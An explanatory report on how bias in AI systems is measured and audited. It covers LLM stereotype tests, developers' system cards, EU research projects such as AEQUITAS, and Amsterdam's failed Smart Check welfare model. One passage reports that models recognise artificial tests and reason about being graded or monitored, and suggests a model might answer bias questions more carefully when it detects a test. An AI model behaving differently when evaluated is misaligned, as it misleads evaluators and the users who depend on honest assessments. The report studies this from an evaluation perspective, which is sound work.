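The researchers also used GPT-4o to find patterns that nobody had thought to look for. It read small batches of answers and proposed differences, such as "uses simpler language". After merging similar proposals, it checked each one against thousands of pairs, and the researchers kept those that remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. Some of these differences may be too small for people to notice. In one example, GPT-4o rated one of two grammar corrections as certain to use simpler language, while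 people slightly preferred the other.

Other studies have the rater score each answer separately. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a model scored long answers from 1 to 4 on four dimensions of bias, and an answer counted as stereotypical if its average was at least 3. An answer with the worst score, 4, on one dimension and 2 on the other three averages 2.5, so it wouldn't count as stereotypical. Two of the paper's authors checked a sample of 200 labels, half of them from tasks that a model had rated. Outside reviewers would have been more independent.

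### Do stereotype scores predict what happens in realistic tasks?

The best direct evidence suggests that standard bias tests don't predict how biased a model will be in realistic use. Lum and colleagues gave seven models three standard tests of stereotypes about gender and occupation. In one, the models had to identify whom "she" referred to in sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients." The researchers then had the models write bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary customers and exercises for people learning English, each about someone in one of 40 occupations.

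They measured bias in three ways. "Skew" is the share of texts about men minus the share about women, averaged over occupations. "Neutrality" is the average size of that gap, regardless of direction. "Stereotype" is the share of texts that match the usual sex for the occupation minus the share that do not. If every story about a nurse features a girl and every story about a mechanic features a boy, the skew is zero, but the other two measures are at their maximum. If every story features a boy, the skew is at its maximum and the stereotype measure is zero.

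Among three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three standard tests. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons (three tasks with three measures each). Choosing a size at random would match the least biased one in three comparisons on average. Results for the other four models, from Google, followed a similar pattern. Results on one realistic task did not predict results on another well either, so a model that wrote balanced bedtime stories could still write one-sided English exercises.

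Seven models from two families are too few to prove that no relationship exists, and all seven are now old. The researchers also wrote the prompts instead of using real requests. But *Redirected, Not Removed* also found that stereotyping in newer models depended on the task. A developer who wants to know whether a model writes fair school materials should therefore test it on writing school materials.

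Realistic tasks may have another advantage, because models often recognise artificial tests, as Vohra and Ravikiran found with identical job applications. When OpenAI tested its GPT-5.6 models, it found very little reasoning about how the model would be graded or monitored in simulated everyday use, and significantly more in some artificial tests. Those tests concerned honesty and other behaviour, not bias, but a model that recognises a stereotype question as a test could also answer it more carefully than it would answer ordinary users.

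*HALF* (2025) combines results from realistic tasks into one score, weighting them by the harm that bias could do. It uses 12 datasets and counts severe harm three times, moderate harm twice and mild harm once. Suppose one model shows bias in 1% of severe tasks, 4% of moderate ones and 10% of mild ones, while a second shows bias in 10%, 4% and 1%. Both average 5%, but their weighted scores are 3.5% and 6.5%, so the weighting correctly favours the first.

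The weights are still a value judgement, and the categories can mislead. *HALF* puts general-purpose chatbots in the mild category, partly because users can usually find information elsewhere. But people also ask general chatbots about chest pain or an eviction notice. Classifying each request by its subject would be safer than classifying it by the type of product.

### What developers' own reports measure

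Developers now publish bias results in system cards, which report on the tests a model went through before release. The bias tests still rely partly on stereotype questions such as those in BBQ, which Google and Anthropic used on models in 2023 and OpenAI used on GPT-5 in 2025. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes BBQ again and also covers political even-handedness and election integrity. The political and election tests are useful, but they mostly concern how a model treats political views, and a model could pass them while giving women worse career advice.

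OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-5.6 uses a version of the name test. The user says hello, gives a name such as Ashley or Brian, and asks for something like a fairy tale. GPT-4o rates the differences between responses to different names. OpenAI picked the test's more than 600 requests because they produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. It describes them as about ten times harder than ordinary traffic, so it divides the share of pairs that show a net stereotype by 10.

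This test is more realistic than BBQ, but the division by 10 is based on an old model, GPT-4o mini. GPT-5.6 may stereotype people in different situations, in which case its stereotyping on the hard requests would no longer be ten times worse than in normal use. The test also compares only male and female names, although the 2024 study included four racial and ethnic groups.

Developers mostly describe recent changes as small. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 performed comparably to Claude Opus 4.8 in tests of bias and integrity, child safety, user wellbeing and compliance with its usage policy. This broad comparison is only weak evidence about bias, because an improvement in one area could offset a decline in another. Developers also choose the tests, run them and decide which results to highlight.

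### Auditing the company, the model and the application

In *Auditing large language models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) propose three layers of audit. A governance audit examines the company that builds the model. A model audit tests the model after its initial training but before release, and an application audit examines each product that uses it. The results of each audit inform the others. This approach helps because a provider cannot foresee every use of its model, and a deployer cannot see how the provider trained it.

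Suppose a public employment office uses a general model to suggest vacancies to job seekers. In the governance audit, auditors would ask the provider who can delay a release because of bias, how it handles complaints, and whether it warns customers before changing the model. In the model audit, they would test the model's career advice under different names and in the languages the office's clients speak. In the application audit, they would test the office's whole system, including the instructions given to the model, the list of vacancies, and how staff use the model's suggestions.

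The application audit might use 400 past requests, each submitted once under a woman's name and once under a man's. Suppose the suggested jobs pay an average of €26,400 for women and €27,500 for men. The auditors then replace the office's instructions with neutral ones, and the gap falls from €1,100 to €100, which is no larger than the difference between two runs with the same name. The instructions are therefore the likely cause. Perhaps the office instructed the model to suggest jobs that similar clients have taken before, which would repeat the pattern of women in lower-paid work. The office can correct that instruction itself. If the gap had stayed at €1,100, the auditors would have examined the vacancies and the model next.

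The example also shows two weaknesses. The office is a small customer and probably cannot make a large AI company disclose its internal records. Mökander and colleagues also deliberately leave open who should conduct the audits and who should make sure that anyone acts on them. The office would also have to keep its 400 requests and rerun them whenever the provider updates the model.

### Other languages and cultures

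Most of the evidence so far comes from tests in English and relies on American ideas about social groups. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* acknowledges that the 2024 study focused on English conversations and common US names. Such a test cannot show how a chatbot treats a user in Warsaw with a Ukrainian-sounding surname.

Translating an English fairness test into another language is rarely enough. In French, a woman who writes that she is "inscrite" (registered) at a job centre reveals her sex through the spelling, so an auditor who only replaces her name with a man's creates a contradictory request. In Spanish, the words for a male and a female doctor usually differ, so the noun can give away the answer to a question about whom "she" refers to. Stereotypes also differ across cultures. *Redirected, Not Removed* includes caste, which a test written for American users could easily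 leave out.

A chatbot can also give worse answers to everyone who writes in a certain language. Anthropic notes that the quality of Claude's output varies by language. Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of questions about benefits correctly in English and 75% in Somali, whatever the user's name. A name test within each language would show no gap, although Somali speakers get wrong answers two and a half times as often. Accuracy can also vary among users writing in English. In a study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, cited by Eloundou and colleagues, GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users whose profiles described them as less educated or less fluent in English.

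Local testers can find problems that a translated test would miss. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority organised an exercise with participants from nine Asian countries. They wrote everyday requests in English and in their own languages, and tried to get four models to produce stereotypes that people in their countries would recognise. They succeeded in both English and the regional languages, and gender stereotypes were the most common kind. Because the participants were looking for bias, their success rate does not measure how often ordinary users encounter it. But auditors can turn the requests that produced stereotypes into a fixed test and repeat it on later models.

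### When should the answers differ?

Sometimes a chatbot should give women and men different answers. If a user asks whether a haemoglobin level of 12.5 grams per decilitre is low, the correct answer is yes for a man and no for a woman, because the World Health Organization's threshold for anaemia is 13 for men and 12 for women who are not pregnant. An audit that penalised every difference would give a higher score to a chatbot that gave both the same answer, even though it would be wrong for one of them.

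However, a name is a poor basis for such advice, because the user may be asking on behalf of a relative and some names are common among both sexes. If the chatbot has only a name, it should ask for the person's sex or give both thresholds. If the user has stated their sex, it should apply the threshold for that sex.

Outside medicine, it is often harder to decide whether a chatbot should use what a person's name suggests about them. Eloundou and colleagues found that ChatGPT might recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. They give one argument for ignoring what names suggest, since names are unreliable, and another for personalising answers where this would help the average user. The second argument is weak for restaurants, because a user who wants Asian food can easily ask for it, and one who doesn't may find the assumption insulting.

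Auditors can decide in advance, for each request, whether a chatbot's answers for different groups should differ, should be the same or may do either. For medical questions, auditors need experts to write the expected answers, and they need to keep those answers up to date. US laboratories used to adjust estimates of kidney function upwards for Black patients, which could delay their treatment. In 2021, specialists recommended a formula that doesn't include race. An auditor who relied on the older formula would penalise a chatbot for giving Black patients correct advice.

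## What have research projects on AI bias built and tested?

Research projects on AI bias have built assessment procedures, software and training courses, but have tested most of them on past records, prototypes or artificial data. Four such projects, AEQUITAS, FINDHR, MAMMOth and BIAS, began in late 2022 with EU funding and formed a cluster. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, AEQUITAS began because nobody knew how to test whether a system complies with principles such as fairness, or how to repair one that does not.

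| Project | Stated objective | Partners include | Test cases | Main products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEQUITAS | Assess and repair AI systems, and help developers design fair ones | University of Bologna, Umeå University, Adecco, Philips, a Bologna hospital, Arcigay, Women in AI | Recruitment (two cases), child neglect, education, skin disease, heart monitoring | Assessment procedures, a mapping method, test software |
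| FINDHR | Prevent, detect and reduce discrimination in algorithmic hiring | Pompeu Fabra University, AlgorithmWatch, Eticas, Randstad, Adevinta | The job platform InfoJobs, the job agency Barcelona Activa | Auditing framework, monitoring protocol, developers' guide, courses |
| MAMMOth | Find and reduce bias that involves several characteristics at once | CERTH (a Greek research centre), University of the Bundeswehr Munich | Credit, face verification, academic citations | Software for measuring and reducing bias |
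| BIAS | Reduce diversity bias of AI in the labour market | Bern University of Applied Sciences, the communications firm LOBA | Recruitment | Interviews, workshops, training, planned open-source software |

The projects judged their success largely by what they produced and how many people they reached. AEQUITAS also set a technical target in its *Purpose and Scope*, which was to move from level 3 or 4 to level 5 on the EU's nine-level scale of technology readiness. A technology reaches level 5 when it works in a relevant environment, and level 9 when it has proved itself in operation. AEQUITAS could therefore meet this target without making any deployed system fairer.

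### How the parts of AEQUITAS fit together

AEQUITAS examines a system using workshops to identify possible harms, a map to trace how information moves between people and software, and a test environment to measure bias.

The workshops bring together lawyers, developers, ethicists and people from affected groups. One procedure, TAIRA, starts with "question zero", which is whether to use AI at all. Others cover effects on fundamental rights, data handling, model design and how staff interpret the output.

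The map is called an information flow model, and AEQUITAS's *Introduction* defines its two elements. An information site is anything that holds information, such as a CV, a database or a recruiter's impression. An information channel turns that information into something new, such as a score or a shortlist. A person or program that ranks candidates counts as a channel. The modellers interview people who know the process, draw the map and ask them to correct it. They then mark where bias could arise, which later steps would remove it or pass it on, and whom it would harm.

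Suppose a client asks a recruitment firm for a "young salesman". Software rewrites the request in neutral language, so the matching program never receives the original words. But the recruiter has read them and may remember them when choosing whom to interview. The map would show this second route from the client's request to the shortlist, which a test of the software would miss.

The test environment, called the Experimenter, lets users upload data, choose the groups and outcomes to compare, and calculate measures such as the impact ratio. They can then apply a correction to the data, the training or the output, and measure again. A generator supplies synthetic data, meaning artificial records or images that resemble real ones. Users can balance these data or skew them deliberately to see when a correction fails. A questionnaire called FairBridge helps users choose the measures and corrections.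 The organisation's managers answer it, so they still decide what counts as fair.

### Six cases, one deployed AI system

| Case | What the team examined | Was the AI in use? | Main reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adecco | One day of job recommendations | Yes | Software penalised distance from the employer |
| Akkodis | 21,377 recruitment records from 2019 to 2023 | No, people made the decisions | No figures in the case report |
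| Child neglect | A checklist on 35 past cases, and GPT-3.5 on over 21,000 admissions | No | Checklist found all 17 confirmed cases |
| Education | 83,857 records of students' results | No | Correcting for family background worked best |
| Skin disease | About 300 photographs, plus synthetic ones | No | Impact ratio rose from 0.5–0.7 to 0.8–1.0 |
| Heart monitoring | Age, sex and diagnoses in a small dataset | No | Impact ratio close to 1 with synthetic records |

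AEQUITAS's *Use Cases Overview* concludes that organisations can improve fairness without sacrificing performance, but the individual reports support a weaker conclusion. In the heart-monitoring case, for example, accuracy and precision fell slightly after one of the corrections.

Adecco's software compares CVs with vacancies and gives recruiters a ranked list. According to AEQUITAS's *Introduction and background* on the case, the information flow model showed that the software lowers the scores of candidates who live further from the employer. Distance may matter for a job with early shifts, but the penalty can disadvantage a minority that lives mostly outside the city. AEQUITAS recommended removing the penalty or applying it only where a vacancy requires it. Recruiters could not see the sub-scores behind each ranking, so they could not easily tell when distance had lowered someone's ranking.

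In *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2025) also apply the method to a real recruitment process. They work at Umeå University, a project partner, so their paper is not independent evidence. In the Adecco case, company representatives found the map accurate and useful. A trade unionist and a human rights activist were more critical, partly because the method's definition of bias leaves open whether that bias is wrong.

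The Adecco data contain only the ten best matches for each job, according to *Dataset and use-case context*, so they leave out the candidates who missed the list. Suppose a list contains three women and seven men. If the database held 30 suitable women and 70 suitable men, the selection rate would be 10% for both. If it held 50 of each, the rates would be 6% for women and 14% for men, giving an impact ratio of 0.43.

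The team then tried three corrections on the exported data. The best was adversarial debiasing, which trains a second model to predict a person's group from what the first model has learned, and penalises the first model when the prediction is correct. AEQUITAS describes the improvement as significant but gives no figures, and does not report any change to the software that Adecco's recruiters use.

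The Akkodis case concerns recruiters at a large engineering company in Italy. AEQUITAS had a separate record for each step of a candidate's progress, which could show where a gap between groups starts. But an analyst who treated each record as a different person would give extra weight to candidates who got further. The team also removed citizenship to protect people's identities, which makes it harder to check how recruiters treated foreign candidates.

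A project press release that Emexmag reprinted claims much more than either report. It says the everyday effect of the recruiting pilot is that qualified candidates are evaluated "purely on merit". To support that claim, the project would have needed to follow later applicants through a changed recruiting process.

### The decision not to predict child neglect

AEQUITAS used a language model to extract rules from clinical manuals, and turned them into a checklist to help emergency doctors spot child neglect and abuse. Its five questions cover injuries that do not fit the explanation, unjustified delays in seeking care, signs of neglect, contradictory medical histories, and unusual behaviour between child and carer. The team decided against training a model to predict the neglect and abuse flag in the Bologna hospital's records because the data were too limited and too sensitive.

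Evaluators applied the checklist to 17 children with confirmed cases and 18 unaffected children. It identified all 17 and wrongly flagged two of the 18. AEQUITAS reports an accuracy of about 89%, but these counts give 94% (33 of 35). The 89% figure matches both the precision (17 of 19) and the share of unaffected children it cleared (16 of 18).

Such a small test leaves much uncertainty, because a checklist that misses one case in ten would still find all 17 about one time in six. The sample also contained far more abuse than is normal in an emergency department. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 children suffer neglect or abuse. If the checklist flags all 10 and one in nine of the others, as in the test, it will wrongly flag 110 children and its precision will be only 8%.

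The team also had GPT-3.5 answer the five questions for more than 21,000 hospital admissions. The model often inferred suspicion from emotional or ambiguous wording in doctors' notes. AEQUITAS reports around 5% false positives, or roughly 1,000 admissions if that percentage applies to all of them. Giving the model five worked examples improved its precision, but the team still considered full automation unsuitable.

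Choosing not to predict was sensible, since a model trained on the hospital's flags could have repeated doctors' prejudices. But the checklist may also be biased, because a parent without a car or paid leave may bring a child to hospital late for reasons unrelated to neglect. One aim of the case was to reduce ethnic and socioeconomic bias, yet the reported tests do not compare families by ethnic origin or income.

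### Predicting which students need help

In the Canary Islands, researchers explored whether a model could use test results and questionnaires from the third year of primary school to predict later performance. Schools could then offer extra lessons to students at risk of falling behind. AEQUITAS applied all three parts of its method here, although no school was using the model.

The information flow model revealed a serious gap in the data, which do not record who had already received extra lessons. If struggling students improved because of those lessons, a model trained on the data could predict that similar students will recover without help. Family questionnaire data were also missing for 20% to 40% of students in each year group, who may differ from the rest.

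The most successful correction had two stages, which Marrero, Marrero and colleagues (2024), in *AI-fairness and equality of opportunity*, also propose. The first stage estimates each student's score from circumstances such as parents' education. The second trains the prediction model on what remains, which the researchers attribute to individual effort. (It also includes luck, illness and anything else the questionnaires missed.)

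Whether this correction is fair depends on how the school uses the prediction. Suppose one student's background predicts a score of 390 and she gets 395, while another's predicts 560 and he gets 520. Their remainders are +5 and −40. A school that offers extra lessons to students with the lowest remainders would choose him, even though her score is in the lowest of the agency's four bands and his is in the second highest. The correction makes more sense for selecting students for an advanced course, where it would give her credit for doing better than her background predicted.

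AEQUITAS also found that many more models counted as fair when it compared students who spent similar amounts of time studying. But study time can itself reflect disadvantage. For example, a girl may study less because she looks after her younger brothers every evening.

### Synthetic patients and the 5% limit

The skin-disease model learned from about 300 photographs of children at the Bologna hospital, most of whom had light skin. AEQUITAS used an image generator to create pictures of the same diseases on darker skin and added them to the training data. The impact ratio rose from 0.5–0.7 to 0.8–1.0, while accuracy stayed above 85%.

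This evidence is encouraging but weak. The team set aside 20% of the photographs for testing, or about 60. If six of them showed darker skin, one different diagnosis would move that group's rate by 17 percentage points. The impact ratio is also a poor main measure for medical diagnosis, because a disease may be more common in one group. AEQUITAS reports that error rates, which are more relevant, became more balanced, but it gives no figures.

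The team did not intend to deploy the model in its current form, and the team's information flow model raised doubts about whether to build such a tool at all. If parents used it at home and it missed a disease, they could be falsely reassured and delay treatment. If family doctors used it, they could catch more of its mistakes, but the tool would save few appointments because the child would already be at the surgery.

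Outside researchers have also tried this approach. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias in Skin Cancer* (2026) concludes that synthetic images can substantially reduce bias. It reports 92.14% accuracy for a model trained with them, but this overall figure does not show how well the model works on dark skin.

The heart-monitoring case shows how synthetic data can make a fairness score almost meaningless. AEQUITAS calls its dataset a "toy example" and gives the number of patients as 32 in one place and 75 in another. The team generated ten artificial patients of each sex for every diagnosis. The impact ratios then came out close to 1, which was almost inevitable with the sexes balanced. If a disease affects one sex more often, balancing the records removes information that a doctor needs. The test did not use Philips's synthetic heart signals because they had no demographic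 data.

AEQUITAS found that its methods stopped working well when a group made up less than about 5% of the data. In the skin-disease case, synthetic images began to help less. In the education case, the correction for family background became less effective when the team used synthetic records to deliberately shrink some groups.

A generator can only learn from the examples in its training data. In a set of 300 photographs, 5% is 15, split among several diseases. The generator can change the lighting or skin colour in a picture, but it has little basis for showing how a rare disease looks on dark skin if the training data contains no example. AEQUITAS reports colour errors and excessive smoothing in its images of rare diseases.

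The 5% figure should not become a general rule, because the number and variety of real examples probably matter as well as the percentage. In the education data, 5% is about 4,200 records, which contain much more information than 15 photographs.

Adding synthetic images also has a limit, as the skin-disease model became slightly less stable when they made up more than 60% of its training data. Suppose 270 of a hospital's 300 photographs show light skin, 15 show intermediate skin and 15 show dark skin. Making the three groups equal would take 510 synthetic images, or 63% of the enlarged set. The hospital would then do better to collect more real photographs.

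### FINDHR's work with recruiters and job seekers

FINDHR worked more closely with real recruitment than most of the AEQUITAS cases did. Its researchers tested their encrypted monitoring method on InfoJobs' records and audited the records of Barcelona Activa. Both studies measured outcomes for real applications or candidates, but neither tested whether changing the process would improve those outcomes.

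The project's auditing framework covers the data before training, the model during training and the results afterwards, according to CORDIS's *Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation*. For a CV-ranking tool, an auditor might first check whether past hires include enough women. The auditor could then look for proxies for gender in the model, such as career breaks, and finally compare how equally qualified women and men rank.

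An audit examines a system at one point in time, while the monitoring protocol sets out how an employer can keep checking the system's results and still comply with both data protection and anti-discrimination law.

FINDHR also consulted groups that face discrimination and asked people to donate data, including CVs. By April 2024 it had more than 1,000 complete submissions, mostly in Spanish. Donated CVs are more realistic than invented ones, but Spanish-speaking volunteers may not resemble applicants in Germany or Poland.

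AlgorithmWatch's *Just Hiring! How to Reduce Discrimination when Using Algorithms in Recruitment* presents three toolkits, for different audiences, with the project's final advice on preventing discrimination in recruitment. To find out whether the advice works, an employer would have to compare its hiring results before and after following it.

### MAMMOth's pilots and BIAS's workshops

MAMMOth looked for bias against people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, and extended this work from tables to images and networks. CORDIS's *Multi-Attribute, Multimodal Bias Mitigation in AI Systems* describes three pilots. The first covered credit scoring and debt repayment, and the second remote identity checks, in which software compares a customer's face with an official photograph. The third examined how search engines such as Google Scholar affect how visible academics are.

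A customer whom the identity-check software fails to recognise may be unable to open a bank account online. Researchers in the project analysed demographic bias in face verification and created extra training images by swapping faces in identity documents and selfies. CORDIS lists these studies and a report on all three pilots, but gives no error rates by group. Showing an improvement would require comparing how often the software rejects genuine customers and accepts impostors in each group before and after training on the new images.

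The MAMMOth project ended in October 2025. Its products include FairBench, a library of fairness measures, and MAI-BIAS, a toolkit for finding and reducing bias in data and models. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich (UniBw, 2025) reports that the project held more than 30 workshops and reached over 12,000 organisations. These figures indicate how widely the project publicised its work, but the organisations it reached may never have used the software.

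BIAS put more effort into asking people about AI at work. CORDIS's *Mitigating Diversity Biases of AI in the Labor Market* describes plans to survey at least 4,000 workers in 31 countries and interview 365 developers, employers, employees and trade unionists. Each partner was also to hold two workshops with 35 people, including job applicants, personnel specialists and AI developers, for a total of at least 490 workshop participants.

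The organisers planned to invite the same people to both workshops where possible, and to use their comments to develop the project's technology. Returning participants could then see whether the developers had listened. But these were plans, and attendance alone would not show that the workshops changed anything. Better evidence would be a record of a feature that participants criticised, what the developers did about it and whether later tests found less bias.

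Publications from the BIAS project address a gap in other research by measuring bias in German-language models and prompts. The project also planned to assess its own technology with the European Commission expert group's checklist.

### Are the tools in use?

Many of the tools remain available, but there is little public evidence that organisations outside the projects use them on live systems. Women in AI (2025), an AEQUITAS partner, announced in October 2025 that the Experimenter was ready for companies and researchers, but AEQUITAS's documentation still describes the project as under active development. MAMMOth's software is on GitHub and on AI-on-Demand, a European platform for sharing AI resources.

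AEQUITAS has made the most specific claims about uptake. According to its final summary on CORDIS, EU guidance on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under a regulator's supervision, draws on the project's methods, and Italy's "AI Factory" programme is integrating them. Both could bring the methods to many future systems. AI-on-Demand's *AEQUITAS* (2025), written by the project's own communications team, reports that all the partner companies have committed to using the tools internally. They made that commitment as the funding ended, and it would be more convincing if a company published the results of using the tools.

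Outsiders can check only part of the evidence for the tools. Ciatto, Giovanelli and colleagues (2024) released the student data under an open licence in *Unfair Inequality in Education*, while the project restricts access to the data from Adecco, Akkodis and Philips. Protecting job applicants' records is reasonable, but outside researchers cannot freely repeat the analysis of the only deployed AI system among the six cases.

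The tools also need maintenance. Participants in the child-neglect workshop found that the procedure for identifying illegal social scoring already needed updating to match the European Commission's latest guidance. If nobody pays for such updates, a company could follow the procedure correctly and reach an outdated conclusion about the law.

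## Does a system built to be fair stay fair in use?

A system can pass its fairness tests and still treat groups unequally when an organisation starts using it on new people. Amsterdam learned this in 2023 from a live trial of Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Before the trial, the city had found that the model wrongly flagged men and foreign nationals more often than other applicants, corrected it and tested it again. In the live trial, the corrected version wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

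### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to the investigations department. Investigators may then request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an account of a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

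The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first selection. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It had good reason to be careful, because the national government, which had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

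City staff trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged everyone who scored above 0.56. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model whose scores are relatively easy to explain.

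The city assessed the effects on privacy and human rights. It consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved the project. It also described the model in the public Algorithm Register. According to the entry, *Researchworthiness*, one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate if necessary, and a third would decide on the benefit.

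After project staff first met with the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, the city reduced the number of variables in the model and removed age. The council still called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, arguing that the model affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, credits the council with "valuable input" on the design, which understates its opposition.

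### The fairness measure and the first test

Amsterdam chose to equalise the "false positive share", which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the total number of people in that group. The false positive rate divides instead by the number of people in the group who did nothing wrong. City officials chose the share because needless investigations do harm, and they wanted to spread that burden evenly. Measuring it also only requires staff to check the applications that the model flagged.

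Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares several measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

On the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, but comparing false positive rates raises that figure to 70%. The measures differ because the groups had different base rates. The figures imply that 60% of non-Dutch applications and 47% of Dutch ones deserved investigation, according to the city's labels. Even if the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26%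 for a Dutch one. The labels themselves are uncertain, since the city admitted that deciding what was "investigation-worthy" involved subjective judgement.

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

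The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

### Correcting the model by reweighting

The data scientists then tried reweighting, which makes some past cases count more than others during training. Suppose the records contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators found problems with 40 of the Western applications and 60 of the others. The data scientists could count each problem case 1.25 times if the applicant was Western and 0.83 times if not, and do the reverse for the cases without problems. In the weighted data, both groups would have problems half of the time. The model would then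 be less likely to treat facts that are common among non-Western applicants as warning signs.

Amsterdam adjusted its weights in these directions, and the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal. In internal tests, the model also appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny.

But full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap. The city did not notice because it had not compared applicants with and without children. Nationality was not one of the model's 15 inputs, so reweighting could only change how the model used those inputs, and they also affected parents' scores. For example, if the model relied less on the number of addresses and more on housing, it might help migrants but flag more families.

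Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned about a similar problem. He pointed out that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

### The live pilot

In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications, from April to July according to the Algorithm Register and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old selection, which made a direct comparison impossible. The register may explain the difference, because it describes employees checking the model's flags. This is a human review, but it does not show whom caseworkers would have picked on their own.

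The model failed on both of the city's main criteria. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged more often than non-Dutch applicants. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than caseworkers' flags had been.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. He and some colleagues wanted about 12 more months to improve it. But in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later explained that it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with an enormous bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

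Data protection law prevented the journalists from seeing individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how they sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals. The journalists therefore had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. However, the figures largely matched the city's internal reports, and the city is unlikely to have invented figures that embarrassed it.

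The register entry now lists Smart Check as "out of use" but still describes the model as fairer and more effective than staff. Anyone who relied on the entry would learn the results of the city's early tests but not those of the pilot.

### Why did the test results not last?

The model's cut-off was probably too low for real applicants. Investigators had found more than half of the cases in the training data worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If the scores were accurate for a pool in which half of the applications deserve investigation, an application scoring 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of deserving it in a pool where 7% do. To flag only applications with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports considers this problem easy to fix, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

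One possible cause is that the applicants had changed. The weights corrected a gap in past data, and they can overcorrect if the gap is smaller among new applicants. Suppose reweighting lowers the false positive share of non-Western applicants by 8 percentage points. This closes the gap if their share was 8 points higher than that of Western applicants, but if it is only 4 points higher among this year's applicants, the correction puts Western applicants at a 4-point disadvantage. Such shifts can happen without any change to the software, as the shrinking gap between women and men in Barcelona's records suggests.

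Chance may also have played a part, because 1,600 applications are not many. If half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, it would have wrongly flagged women 22% more often, but a z-test would give 1.4, which is not significant. If the shares were 20% and 24.4%, z would be 2.1, just above the usual threshold for significance. The gap between women and men in the pilot is weaker evidence than it sounds. But the city had to decide whether to keep using a model whose mistakes could harm people, and the pilot gave it no evidence that the model was fair.

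Staff can also change the results by following or ignoring the score. Amsterdam's employees knew that the model had flagged the applications they checked, and some may have trusted the flag too much. Suppose the model flags 100 applications, of which 40 deserve investigation, and staff wrongly agree with 15 of the other 60 flags. The city would record 45 false positives instead of 60. If staff agree more readily when the applicant is foreign, the records will undercount false positives most for foreign applicants. The city planned written instructions and training to keep staff from relying too much on the flag, but neither the register nor Lighthouse Reports gives figures on how often employees overruled the model. A test environment such as the AEQUITAS Experimenter cannot supply those figures either, because it works on stored data.

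A better trial would have hidden the model's scores while caseworkers made their own selection from the same applications. Investigators could then have examined everyone the model or the caseworkers picked, plus a random sample of the rest, without knowing how each person had been selected. This would have measured the model and the caseworkers on the same people, but it would also have meant investigating some people whom nobody suspected.

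### Was the aim itself wrong?

The Participation Council objected to the purpose of Smart Check, and no bias test could have settled that objection. If caseworkers flag about 7% of applicants and only 3% commit fraud, at least four in seven investigations must be of people who have not committed fraud, although some of them will have made honest mistakes. Spreading needless investigations evenly across groups does not justify carrying out so many. De Zwart suggested that the city could instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply.

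De Koning doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because he thought the group was too emotional about the benefits system. But other benefit recipients also distrust AI. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased their trust in it and did not change their fundamental rejection of it.

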